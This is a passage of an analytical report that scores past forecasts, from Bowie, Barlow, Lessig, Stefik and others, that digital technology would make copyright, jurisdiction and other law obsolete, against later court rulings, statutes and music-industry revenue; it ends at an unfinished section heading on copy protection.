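# How Well Past Forecasts That Technology Would Make Law Obsolete Have Held Up

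## What the forecasts claimed and how they are scored here

From the early 1990s to the 2010s, many writers, company executives, legal scholars and officials forecast that digital technology would make whole areas of law obsolete. Some said that copyright would end because anyone with a computer could copy a song or a book for free. Others expected national governments to lose control of what people did online, tax offices to lose track of income, or constant recording to end privacy. Still others expected software to enforce agreements automatically, with little need for courts. Enough time has passed to compare most of these forecasts with what happened to the law.

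The musician David Bowie made one of the plainest forecasts in a June 2002 interview with the New York Times, which Jon Pareles wrote up as *David Bowie, 21st-Century Entrepreneur* (2002). Bowie said he was fully confident that copyright "will no longer exist in 10 years". He expected recorded music to flow "like running water or electricity", and said musicians had better prepare for a lot of touring because live performance would be the only unique thing left to them.

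Readers have since called the interview both prophetic and mistaken, depending on which sentence they had in mind. Mark Adams (2009), in *Bowie Predicted Spotify And The Like Seven Years Ago*, a post on Bowie's own website, marvelled at its accuracy. Five months before the ten years were up, the technology news site The Next Web (2012) found Bowie "right on target" except on copyright. A blog post, *The absolute transformation of everything that we ever thought about music*, called the copyright sentence unambiguous and "totally wrong". All three verdicts are defensible, which is a good reason to score the parts of a forecast separately.

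### Legal regimes and how they end

A legal regime is a body of rules together with the institutions that apply and enforce them. The copyright regime includes statutes, the courts that hear infringement suits and the societies that collect fees for composers. The income tax regime includes tax offices and the employers who report wages to them.

A regime is obsolete when it has been repealed, become a dead letter or been displaced. Repeal means that a legislature has withdrawn the rule or a court has struck it down. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), for example, the United States Supreme Court struck down Congress's 1996 ban on "indecent" speech online. A dead letter is a rule that remains law although officials do not enforce it and people do not generally obey it. After a court quashed a short-lived exception in 2015, British law again forbade people to copy their own CDs onto their computers,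 but people kept doing it and record companies did not pursue them. Displacement means that something else, such as software, a private contract or a company's policy, now does the rule's job. *Inventing the Future* (Cohn, 2019) describes how large online platforms became "judge, jury and executioner" of what people may say there, a job that would otherwise fall to courts and legislatures.

A regime counts as adapted, not obsolete, if it still does its job after its rules or point of enforcement change. When American radio stations began playing music in the 1920s, composers' societies sold licences to the stations and did not need to collect from listeners. The stations were intermediaries, meaning firms that stand between the parties to an activity and that the law can require to report, block or pay.

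These words can apply to a single rule without applying to the whole regime it belongs to. The British rule on copying CDs may be a dead letter, but it is a small part of a copyright regime that still works, so it does not count as the end of copyright.

### Scoring a forecast part by part

A forecast that technology will make a body of law obsolete usually contains three claims: a technical premise about what the technology will do, a behavioural premise about what people will do with it, and a legal conclusion about what will happen to the law. Some forecasters also give a date. Each part is marked right, partly right, wrong or impossible to score.

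Earlier studies also sorted forecasts by their parts. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool classified 186 old predictions about the telephone by whether they described how people would use it, how society would change, or both. In 2002 Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* applied his categories to 244 statements about the internet from 1993 to 1995. Pool's scheme does not separate predictions about the technology from predictions about its users, and it has no category for law. Scoring forecasts about legal regimes requires that separation and a legal category, because a forecaster can be right about copying or encryption and still misjudge how legislatures, courts and companies will respond.

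Bowie's technical premise, that recorded music would be available on demand everywhere, was right, or close to it. Paid streaming accounts have 837 million users, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* from IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide. But he was wrong about the date. He gave ten years for an "absolute transformation" of music, and after twelve years CDs were still the industry's main source of income, according to *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization. Spotify had 15 million subscribers at the time.

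Bowie's premise about how listeners would behave, part of which he only implied, was partly right. Listeners did move from buying records towards paying for access, as his comparison with water suggests. But his advice about touring implies that recordings would stop earning money, and IFPI puts worldwide revenue from recorded music at $31.7 billion for 2025, the eleventh consecutive year of growth.

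The legal conclusion was wrong, because copyright was in force in June 2012 and still is. In January 2022 Bowie's estate sold the publishing rights to his songs to Warner Chappell Music for more than $250 million, according to trade publications (CBS News, *David Bowie estate sells his songwriting catalog to Warner Chappell Music*, 2022). The buyer paid for a share of the income from radio play, streaming, album sales, advertising and films, and copyright entitles it to that share.

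Bowie was right that music would become available like water or electricity, but it did not follow that copyright would disappear. Households pay for water and electricity, and a supplier can charge for them because it controls the supply. In music, that control comes largely from copyright. Streaming services buy licences because playing songs without them is unlawful. Streaming therefore gave record companies and streaming services a strong reason to keep copyright.

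Bowie also said that authorship and intellectual property were in for "such a bashing". That remark cannot be scored because nobody can say how much criticism or infringement would amount to a bashing, and many forecasts have the same problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study of old forecasts for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, gives pairs of examples. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Although it has dates, it cannot be judged because the forecasters did not say how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

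Others who have tried to grade futurists had the same problem. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, by Dan Luu, reviews the records of several famous futurists but gives John Naisbitt no score because his predictions were too vague. Book and Frontani did not grade their 244 statements, saying that most of the forecasters had worded them in a way that made measurement impossible. They remarked that forecasters who named a date "took the risky route". Their collection includes Brock Meeks's remark that privacy was, or soon would be, the first "road kill" of the information superhighway. Meeks may have meant that secrets would leak, that people would stop caring about privacy, or that courts would offer no remedy, and the forecast's score would depend on which he meant.

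Under Muehlhauser's sensible rule, a vague forecast can be scored only if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result.

Some forecasts also give no date. An undated prediction that copyright will end can never be shown to be wrong, because the end may always come later. For these forecasts, this report marks the date as impossible to score and compares the legal conclusion with the law as of late 2026. This is slightly unfair to forecasters who were thinking a century ahead, but few wrote as if they were.

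The fact that a statute is still in force is weak evidence that the legal regime works. It is enough to refute Bowie, who said that copyright would not exist, but not a forecast that copyright would remain law and lose its effect. That forecast would have looked plausible in the mid-2010s. According to WIPO, online platforms were then distributing music without licences while claiming the protection of "safe harbor" rules, which shield hosts from liability for what their users upload. Recorded music was worth $14 billion a year worldwide, against $29.6 billion in 2024. The American statute containing the safe harbor rules dates from 1998, so reading the statutes in 2014 would not have revealed the problem.

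This report judges the forecasts by whether officials and owners enforce the rules, whether most people comply, and whether the law still achieves its purpose. Revenue is a rough measure of the third. IFPI represents record companies, and its revenue totals do not show how much of the money reached songwriters and performers.

### Where the forecasts come from

The largest collection is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements made by 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Elon professor Janna Anderson compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from the university and Pew Research. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* lists categories for copyright, jurisdiction, privacy and tax, which cover the main legal forecasts of the period. The database includes only statements that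 can be clearly dated, but those statements may not include a date for the predicted event.

Elon University chose not to mark the predictions right or wrong because, in 2003, it judged that it was too early to do so for most of them. It also warns that most of the quotations passed through reporters and editors, who may have misquoted people or left out context. The same caution applies to Bowie, whose words come from a newspaper profile.

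Other forecasts come from manifestos, law review articles, newspaper and magazine columns, and surveys of experts. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, wrote two of the best-known texts, a 1994 essay in *Wired* that likened copyright and patent law to a sinking ship and *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in 1996. Boyle's *The Past and Future of the Internet* (2019) introduces essays by legal scholars who revisited both texts after Barlow's death. Texts of this length are easier to score than press quotations because they set out the premises along with the conclusion. Surveys have a different advantage, which is that some ask about a fixed year. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) counts twelve surveys since 2004, four of which asked experts about 2020.

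These forecasts are not a fair sample of what people expected, because bold forecasts get printed and repeated. The technology blog Techdirt, for example, picked up Bowie's remark on copyright in *Bowie On The Future Of Copyright* and welcomed it as a sign that musicians were "finally realizing the inevitability of this". The blogger who later called Bowie totally wrong already doubted the forecast in 2002. He says that if he had written down a prediction that year, it would probably have been one of "muddling along". He didn't, so a forecast much nearer the truth than Bowie's is missing from the record.

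The Elon database reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anderson's team gathered whatever predictions they found from the period, whether or not they had come true, which guards against picking famous blunders. But they started with a list of 200 "Internet personalities" and searched for those names, and Elon University says that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote books of predictions, are slightly over-represented. Book and Frontani drew mainly on the New York Times and Wired. They cite a study in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to foresee whether a technology would succeed, and note that nobody publishes the seniors' forecasts.

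The share of failed forecasts in any such collection is therefore a poor measure of how well people in general foresaw the future of law. The missing forecasts are mostly dull, and dull forecasts about law have a good chance of being right. Technology may also have displaced some legal rules without anyone forecasting it, and a search through old predictions will never find those cases. The collections are still useful for finding which step in an argument failed, and bold, detailed forecasts are the most useful for this.

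Some of the forecasters were also campaigning. Barlow had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and Cohn, who worked there with him for decades, argues that he was trying to invent the future more than predict it. She cites his 2015 letter to the Washington Post, in which he said he had known that the builders of the internet were also building a surveillance system, and wrote, "I predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start". Cohn disagreed with this tactic at first. She thought his assertions were factually wrong, since governments could hold people to account for what they did online as long as they were physically in some country, and she worried that he was putting at risk liberties others had worked hard to win.

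The letter deserves some caution because Barlow wrote it nineteen years after the *Declaration*, in reply to a critical article, and had a motive to redescribe a failed forecast as strategy. Still, the 1996 text fits his account fairly well. Much of it consists of demands and moral claims, such as the request that governments leave the online world alone. He later admitted that he was a little drunk when he wrote it, during a party at Davos, and that he was trying to sound like Thomas Jefferson.

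People who wanted more law also used forecasts to campaign. An industry that wants stricter copyright, for example, has a motive to forecast its own ruin. In either case, the motive is a reason to doubt that the forecaster believed the forecast, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast came true. Barlow's demands cannot be scored, but his statement that governments lacked "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear" can be, because it is a claim of fact.

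## Copying without cost: the forecast that copyright would end

Copyright gives the author of a book, song or film the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. For most of copyright's history, few people owned the equipment to infringe it on any significant scale, and a publisher could usually find those who did. Computers put that equipment in ordinary homes, and from the early 1980s several writers concluded that copyright could not survive.

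Ithiel de Sola Pool, who classified the old telephone forecasts, was one of the earliest to forecast the end of copyright. In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), he argued that copyright and royalties had developed with the printing press and would become unworkable once people reproduced texts electronically. The law lets anyone read a book but not copy it, and that distinction fails on a computer, which has to copy a text to display it. Pool thought electronic publishing was closer to word of mouth, which had never been subject to copyright.

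John Perry Barlow gave the best-known version of the argument eleven years later. His essay *The Economy of Ideas* appeared in *Wired* in March 1994, and he also circulated it as *Selling Wine Without Bottles*, according to the website History of Information.

### Barlow's argument

In principle, copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words or notes an author chose. Barlow argued that in practice it had always protected physical objects rather than the expression they carried, because publishing a work meant manufacturing an object. Books were hard to make and hard to alter, counterfeiters were easy to spot, and publishers could print a copyright notice and a price on the cover.

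Digitisation separates a work from the physical object that carried it. Barlow expected floppy disks and CD-ROMs to vanish as every computer joined one network, and books, films and records to become patterns of voltage. Someone who sells their knowledge still has it, unlike someone who sells a horse. Digital works are like knowledge in this respect, so people could send copies round the world at no cost, without the owner losing the original or finding out.

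He then argued that the public no longer consented to the rule. At his talks he would ask who had no unauthorised software on their computers, and no more than a tenth of the audience ever raised their hands. He thought that when law and custom diverge that far, custom prevails, and punishing a few people as examples only lowers respect for the law.

Barlow also made one of the purest versions of the law-lag claim, arguing that legislators could not catch up with technology. He wrote that law changes at a pace "second only to geology" while technology lurches forward, and he called the mismatch permanent.

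He concluded that the existing rules would be "a smoking heap sometime in the next decade", which sets the deadline at about 2004. Perhaps no new legal structure would replace them. Writers and musicians would earn their living from live performance, services and continuing relationships with customers, and encryption would guard whatever they still sold by the piece. (He meant patents as well as copyright, though most of his examples concern copying.)

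Barlow's argument also assumes that the law has nobody useful to act against except the person who makes the copy, a premise he touched on only in passing. He considered two kinds of intermediary and dismissed both. Music publishers had recently sued CompuServe, an online service, over songs that its subscribers had uploaded. Barlow thought CompuServe could not control what passed between its customers and probably should not be responsible for it. He was a member of ASCAP, one of the composers' societies that license music to broadcasters, and he said that its monitoring was wildly approximate and that nobody should imitate it. Much of the later change in copyright came through firms like CompuServe and licences like ASCAP's.

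### Lance Rose's reply

In a *Wired* article called "The Emperor's Clothes Still Fit Just Fine", Lance Rose, a lawyer who wrote about online services, answered the view that copyright was dying. The article appeared in February 1995, eleven months after Barlow's essay. Elon University logs it under 1 January 1994, but the same entry describes a 1995 article and links to issue 3.02 of the magazine. A post to the cypherpunks mailing list, *Lance Rose writes anti-cryptoanarchy in WIRED* (1995), also places it in the February issue.

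Rose accepted most of the technical premise. In a passage that Elon University also preserves, he wrote that anyone careful could now infringe copyright on a large scale without getting caught. He denied that this mattered, because businesses built on copyright had never depended on stopping every infringement. Street vendors had sold bootleg tapes for years while record companies made record profits. Copyright businesses needed the law only to keep piracy in public markets low enough that owners could charge for their work. Online services that wanted to stay in business would discourage open piracy, and the police could find any pirate operation large enough to hurt sales. Rose also expected copyright owners to use software agents to search the network for anonymous copies, which would then disappear "like shooting stars", according to Elon University's entry.

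The cypherpunk who posted about the article called it twisted but agreed that copyright would survive. The post argued that most people feel uncomfortable about stealing even when they cannot be caught. So by early 1995 readers had seen both policing and conscience offered as reasons for copyright's survival.

### Free copies that owners could trace

Barlow was right that copying would cost nothing. Anyone with an internet connection and easily obtained software can now share music with strangers, as Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Barlow was also mostly right that physical containers would vanish. Subscription streaming earned 69.6% of recorded-music revenue in 2025, according to That Eric Alper's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Top $30 Billion For the First Time* (2026), a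 music blog post. But discs remain, and sales of physical formats grew again that year.

He was wrong that owners would not find out. On a file-sharing network, a computer that offers a file has to reveal its address to the others, and an investigator's computer can be one of them. The record companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to collect addresses this way. Over about two years, its software sent Cox, an American internet provider with some six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of infringement at particular addresses. But an address identifies only an account, which several people may use. If someone downloads a song in a coffee shop, the internet provider cannot tell which of the shop's customers did it.

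Rose therefore correctly predicted the software agents but misjudged what they would achieve. The notices identified where infringement was happening, but Cox decided how to respond. It warned subscribers after the second notice, suspended service after further ones and considered ending it after thirteen. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in the period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. The Supreme Court recorded both figures without choosing between them.

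### Finding someone to hold responsible

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, well within Barlow's decade. Copyright owners had told Congress much the same thing as Barlow, that quick and easy digital copying would spread infringement everywhere, while technology companies feared ruinous liability for what their customers did. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the compromise, a set of safe harbor rules that limit an online service's liability if it meets certain conditions. The service must have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A host must also run a notice-and-takedown system, in which a copyright owner notifies the host that an upload infringes, the host removes it, and the uploader can object. Services may choose not to meet the conditions,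 but they then lose the protection.

This answered Barlow's point about CompuServe. A host doesn't have to monitor everything its users send, because copyright owners look for infringing copies and the host only has to act on their notices. The forecast of uncontrollable copying was also one of the reasons for the statute, so it was partly self-defeating.

Napster tested whether a service that hosted no music could be liable for its users' copying. From 1999 it let people copy music from each other's computers and kept a central index of the files. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that the record companies suing Napster were likely to win, because it knew what its users were copying and could bar them from the index. The service closed that summer. Grokster and similar programs then worked without a central index. Their makers could cite a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to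 hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the Court left that decision in place but ruled that a company that actively encourages infringement is responsible for it, whatever else its product can do. Grokster had, among other things, advertised its program to former Napster users.

Record companies also sued the people doing the copying. From 2003 they brought cases against tens of thousands of Americans, most of whom settled. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful, so the few trials produced large awards. A jury ordered a student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs. In late 2008 the companies announced that they would end their mass lawsuits against individuals. This supports Barlow's remark about hanging a few scapegoats. Eighteen years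 later Thomas wrote in Cox that online infringement is so widespread that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

The remaining targets were the companies that sold internet connections. In 2018 Sony and other music companies sued Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024 but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. The majority held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Barlow would have welcomed the court's reasoning that internet providers cannot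 tell one user of an account from another and cannot directly control what people do with a connection.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to the rule. In her view it consigns the safe harbor "to obsolescence", because a provider with no realistic risk of liability has no reason to qualify for protection. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the provision would no longer do anything. If Sotomayor is right, one part of the 1998 Act no longer has any practical effect for companies that sell internet access. The effect on hosts is less clear, since courts may still hold them liable on other grounds, such as profiting directly from infringement they could have stopped. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress watch whether online services stop complying with the safe harbor's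 conditions, and notes that Congress could make them compulsory.

Copyright owners dropped similar suits against other providers after the ruling. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN, one of the last defendants, asked a New Jersey court to dismiss a case that had run since 2019.

Copyright owners can also ask courts to order internet providers to block pirate sites. British courts have done this since 2011. In the United States, the idea had been politically untouchable since 2012, when Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act after mass protests. Two bills from September 2026 would let federal courts order the blocking of foreign pirate sites. Van der Sar compares them in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. Representative Darrell Issa's American Copyright Protection Act would cover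 broadband companies, the directory services that turn site names into addresses, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server to hide its destination. It would apply to services with at least 100,000 monthly users or subscribers in the country. The DEFEND IP Act, from Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline and four senators, would cover broadband companies with at least 50,000 subscribers and the largest directory services, but not VPNs. Issa's bill would allow blocking of a site that had only limited commercial purpose beyond infringement, while the DEFEND IP Act would require that it have none.

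A site-blocking law that does not cover VPNs leaves an obvious way round it, but extending the law to VPNs burdens a tool that people use for many other purposes.

Barlow was partly right about the pace of law. The law did lag, but the gap did not keep widening as he said it would. Legislators acted within four years and courts shut Napster down within about two, but the suit against Cox took eight years and ended by removing an enforcement method that copyright owners had spent a decade building.

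### What happened to the money

Recorded music is the best test of the premise that people won't pay for what they can copy for free, because songs were small files and people copied them before other works. Revenue peaked in 1999, the year Napster appeared, and then fell by more than a third. It has more than doubled since its low of $14 billion in 2014 and rose by 6.4% in 2025, according to IFPI.

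That rise took revenue above $30 billion for the first time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*, which adds that IFPI's totals are wholesale figures, meaning money paid to labels, distributors and artists. Older figures for the CD era are often retail sales, which makes them look higher. The record is also not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so the industry still earns considerably less in real terms than it did at its peak.

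Economists disagreed for years about how much of the fall was due to file sharing. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) matched records of downloads from file-sharing servers in late 2002 to American album sales. Popular albums sell well and also attract downloads, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used German school holidays, when German teenagers were at home sharing music, which changed the supply of files without changing American tastes. They found an effect on sales that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economist Stan Liebowitz criticized their data and method, and argued that file sharing could account for the whole decline. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel (2006) surveyed college students and reached an estimate between these two, that each album downloaded reduced purchases by about a fifth of an album.

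Most later studies disagree with the no-effect result and find some harm, but the exact rate matters little for the forecast. Even if Liebowitz is right that copying caused all of the fall, the industry was still collecting $14 billion at its lowest point, ten years after Barlow's deadline. Rose's forecast also held up badly. He had said that undetectable copying would not make "a hair's breadth of difference" to most sellers, but record companies declined for fifteen years because of copying or something that arrived at the same time.

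Several studies have tried to measure whether enforcement brought buyers back. American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a huge file-hosting site, in January 2012. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith (2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in twelve countries and found that they did better after the closure where the site had been more popular, as expected if the closure had helped sales. They estimated that it raised digital revenue for the studios in their data by 6.5% to 8.5% over the following eighteen weeks. Christian Peukert, Jörg Claussen and Tobias Kretschmer found that blockbusters earned more in cinemas after the closure but some mid-sized films earned less, possibly because people who pirate a film also recommend it to friends who pay.

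Under a 2009 law, the French agency Hadopi sent warnings to people whose internet connections had been reported for copyright infringement, with a fine and temporary disconnection as the final threat. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. As public awareness of the law grew, French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the other countries. They rose more for heavily pirated genres such as rap than for classical music or jazz, which makes coincidence less likely. But the study covered only one store in a fairly small market, and the gain followed publicity about penalties that the agency had barely begun to use. The French government withdrew the disconnection penalty in 2013.

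A study of British site blocking by the same group helps explain why single enforcement actions often disappoint. When courts ordered internet providers to block one large site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. Blocking many sites at once in 2013 and 2014 did increase the use of paid services. Smith and Danaher worked in a research centre that took gifts from the film industry's trade association, which is a reason to want replication. The direction of their results is still plausible, because fewer people will make a large effort to avoid paying than a small one.

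None of these effects is big enough to explain the recovery since 2014. The better explanation is that licensed services became easier to use than pirate ones at a price most listeners would accept. Barlow predicted part of this. He thought that shareware (programs that users tried first and paid for later on trust) had failed mainly because paying was a nuisance, and that creators would earn far more once payment became automatic. He didn't consider that automatic payment would suit large companies licensing copyrighted catalogues even better than it suited creators selling directly.

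Piracy has continued. The tracking firm MUSO counted roughly 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, most of them for television, films and comics, and about 14 billion to music sites. Visits are a crude measure, since a visitor may watch a whole film or leave at once. In music, the field Barlow and Bowie knew best, unauthorised copying is now small beside 837 million paying accounts. Music copyright is enforced and not generally ignored, so it does not meet the test for a dead letter. Software copyright may have been closer to one when, by Barlow's account, nine in ten people in a room had an unlicensed program.

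Barlow's main forecast was partly right about the technology, because copies became free, although they could still be detected. It was also partly right about behaviour, since people copied in enormous numbers, but many of them paid once someone offered a convenient service. Its legal conclusion and its date were both wrong. Pool was right about the technology, and he gave no date to score. His legal conclusion was wrong for copyright as a whole, although he had a point about royalties on each copy, since streaming companies pay for plays under a licence and do not sell copies. Rose was right about the legal conclusion but wrong about the size of the damage.

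### What Barlow said about speech and payment

Barlow's warning about enforcement has held up better than his forecast that copyright would collapse. He wrote that as the old methods failed, owners would enforce their rights more widely and harshly, which would inevitably threaten freedom of speech. He thought the danger might come less from governments than from "corporate legal departments".

Under notice and takedown, a host that removes a work on request keeps its legal protection, while a host that refuses risks liability for a stranger's upload. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, nearly all of them automated, and judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity. In about 4%, the targeted material was clearly not the work the sender owned. A mistaken notice can remove lawful speech without any judge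 seeing it, and few uploaders object, because they would have to give their names and risk a lawsuit.

Site blocking shows the forecast working in the other direction. SOPA failed largely because millions of people believed it would damage lawful sites, and even the sponsors of the new bills have accepted that criticism. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the press release for the DEFEND IP Act, concedes that earlier efforts "threatened free speech" and promises clear evidence and a court order before any blocking. Issa's bill would provide up to $250,000 in compensation for wrongful blocking caused by the copyright owner's error. But *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026), written for Barlow's old organisation, the EFF, calls site blocking a deeply flawed idea that would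 undermine basic internet infrastructure.

The forecast about speech was partly right. Private enforcement did affect lawful material, but "inevitably" was too strong, because protest stopped the harshest American proposal and those that followed are narrower.

He also made some statements that he hoped would not look silly in fifty years, which would be the 2040s. One was that the economy would rest more on relationships than on possession and would be continuous, more like a ticket to an endless show than the purchase of a thing. A streaming subscription fits that description almost exactly. Another was that protection would depend far more on ethics and technology than on law. So far this looks wrong, because the technology is used alongside licences that courts enforce, and Congress gave legal backing to copy-protection software itself. He also said that direct marketing was killing advertising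 as a way to pay for media. This was wrong about the web, much of which is funded by advertising, although advertisers now target individuals much as direct marketers did.

Barlow's own band, the Grateful Dead, had shown how musicians could earn a living without relying much on copyright. It let fans tape concerts from the early 1970s and became, by his account, the biggest concert draw in America. The free tapes advertised concerts that only the band could give. This was a good argument for live acts, but novelists and software companies have no equivalent of the concert, and they kept relying on copyright.

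### The opposite forecast: copyright without end

Barlow described copyright as dead and as growing, sometimes in the same paragraph. Zittrain's 2019 tribute, *John Perry Barlow's Call for Persuasion Over Power*, quotes Barlow's complaint that companies were fencing off a common resource, as though someone had claimed to own the air and water. Many legal scholars shared the complaint but expected copyright to become too strong.

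In 1995, a Senate committee considered a bill to add twenty years to every copyright, including those on works already published. The American constitution allows copyright only for "limited times". Peter Jaszi, a law professor at American University, warned the committee about perpetual copyright "on the installment plan". He testified that if Congress extended the term whenever valuable works were about to enter the public domain, each term would be finite but the copyrights would never expire.

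For eight years events matched his forecast. Congress passed the copyright term extension in 1998, the same month as the DMCA, and no copyright on a published work expired for the next twenty years. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, with reasoning that left Congress room to extend terms again.

Congress did not extend the term again. As the twenty years added in 1998 ran out, the trade groups that had wanted that extension did not ask for another, and on 1 January 2019 works published in 1923 entered the public domain. The public campaigns against the 1998 law and the defeat of SOPA had probably discouraged another attempt. Jaszi's slogan was part of those campaigns, so it may have helped to prevent the extension he forecast, though nobody can show how much it contributed. He gave no date, and a later Congress could still extend the term, but he was wrong about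 what lawmakers would do at the next deadline. Another year's works have entered the public domain every January since, and the books, films and songs published in 1930 did so on 1 January 2026.

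## Software in place of law: copy protection and self-executing contracts

A speed limit is a legal rule, which drivers can break, though the police may punish them afterwards. A speed cap set by a car's computer is a technical rule, which drivers cannot break unless they tamper with the car. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) describes software rules as automated, because no person decides each case; immediate, because the software prevents the forbidden act; and plastic, because programmers can write almost any rule they can describe precisely.

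Barlow expected digital technology to leave copyright owners with almost no control, but other writers in the 1990s expected companies to write their own rules into software and gain more control than the law had ever given them.

### Code as a regulator

Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that network designs and system settings impose rules on the people who use them. He took the title from the *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed independently of any king. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, illustrates Reidenberg's point with web browsers. A printed magazine keeps no record of who reads it, but browser makers designed browsers to record the pages a user visits. Recording became the default, and users could change it only where the makers had provided a setting. Reidenberg expected people online to still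 need law, as the merchants had, and he wanted lawmakers to take part in technical design.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, made the bolder forecast in *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), a talk given in Taipei. He named four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical or technical surroundings. Online, the architecture is code. Lessig said the internet could become "the most fully, and extensively, regulated space" in history, at a time when most commentators thought governments could not control it.

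Lessig's argument started from *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 ruling on indecent speech online. Unlike a shopkeeper, a website in 1995 could not see that a customer was a child. The court therefore found that keeping children away from adult material would burden everyone else too heavily. Lessig thought the judges had mistaken the internet of 1995 for the only possible one. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into the network anonymously, while Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace what each one did. Both networks used the same underlying protocols. Lessig expected the wider internet to become more like Harvard's, partly because governments would push it that way. People had owed much of their freedom to the difficulty of watching them, and code would make watching easy and invisible.

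Lessig's technical premise was right, as most people now use the internet through accounts tied to a phone number or a payment card. His example became relevant again in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. At least 21 other states had similar laws by then. But Lessig thought only hackers could choose whether to obey code, and anyone in Texas can now buy a VPN that makes them appear to be somewhere else.

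At an event for the talk's twentieth anniversary, the law professor Ruth Okediji said that "Larry was right", according to Harvard Law School. Her verdict is fair about the direction of change. Lessig's superlative can't be tested, because nobody has a measure of how regulated a space is and he spoke only of a potential.

He also predicted that code would displace the rules of national governments as the internet became a main place for business and social life. This was mostly wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with his point that governments can order changes to code, as Texas did. Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, observes that Lessig's book described a struggle between separate forces, while Reidenberg looked for places where officials could intervene in technical design. Reidenberg's account has held up better.

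### The forecast of perfect control over copies

Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replied directly to Barlow in *Shifting the Possible* (Stefik, 1996). He forecast that trusted systems, meaning devices that reliably follow the rules attached to a file, would give authors and publishers "more, not less, control over their work".

In Stefik's design, the publisher attaches a list of rights to each work and sets a price or condition for each right. One right might cover playing a song for an hour and another printing three copies. A reader could lend a book to a friend for a week, during which the reader's own copy would not open. Then the friend's copy would stop working and the reader's would work again.

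Before sending a file, the seller's computer has to confirm that the buyer's device is a trusted one:

1. The device sends a certificate from a registry, which contains the device's public key.
2. The seller's computer encrypts a random number with that key and sends it back.
3. Only a device with the matching private key can decrypt the number and return it, so a thief gains nothing by copying the certificate.
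4. The two machines then agree on a temporary key for sending the file, and the device bills the buyer automatically.

(Automatic billing of this kind was still a live enough idea in 2008 for a survey to ask experts about it.)

A person who wanted to copy a page for a review would get an error message if the publisher had not granted that right. The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying like this without permission, but a fair use defence does not help someone who cannot make the copy. Stefik thought low prices would settle most such disputes, but even he did not expect software to work alone. He wanted a new body, the Digital Property Trust, to certify devices, insure publishers against leaks and give special licences to teachers and librarians.

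Lessig made nearly the same forecast. According to the lawyer Mike Godwin's 1999 review of Lessig's book *Code*, Lessig rejected the common view that copyright would crumble online and feared that copy protection would make fair use meaningless. In *Property and Contract on the Internet*, William Fisher of Harvard also foresaw a shift from copyright towards contracts and technical protection, and argued that courts should support it but impose limits to protect the public.

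### Why copy protection failed in music

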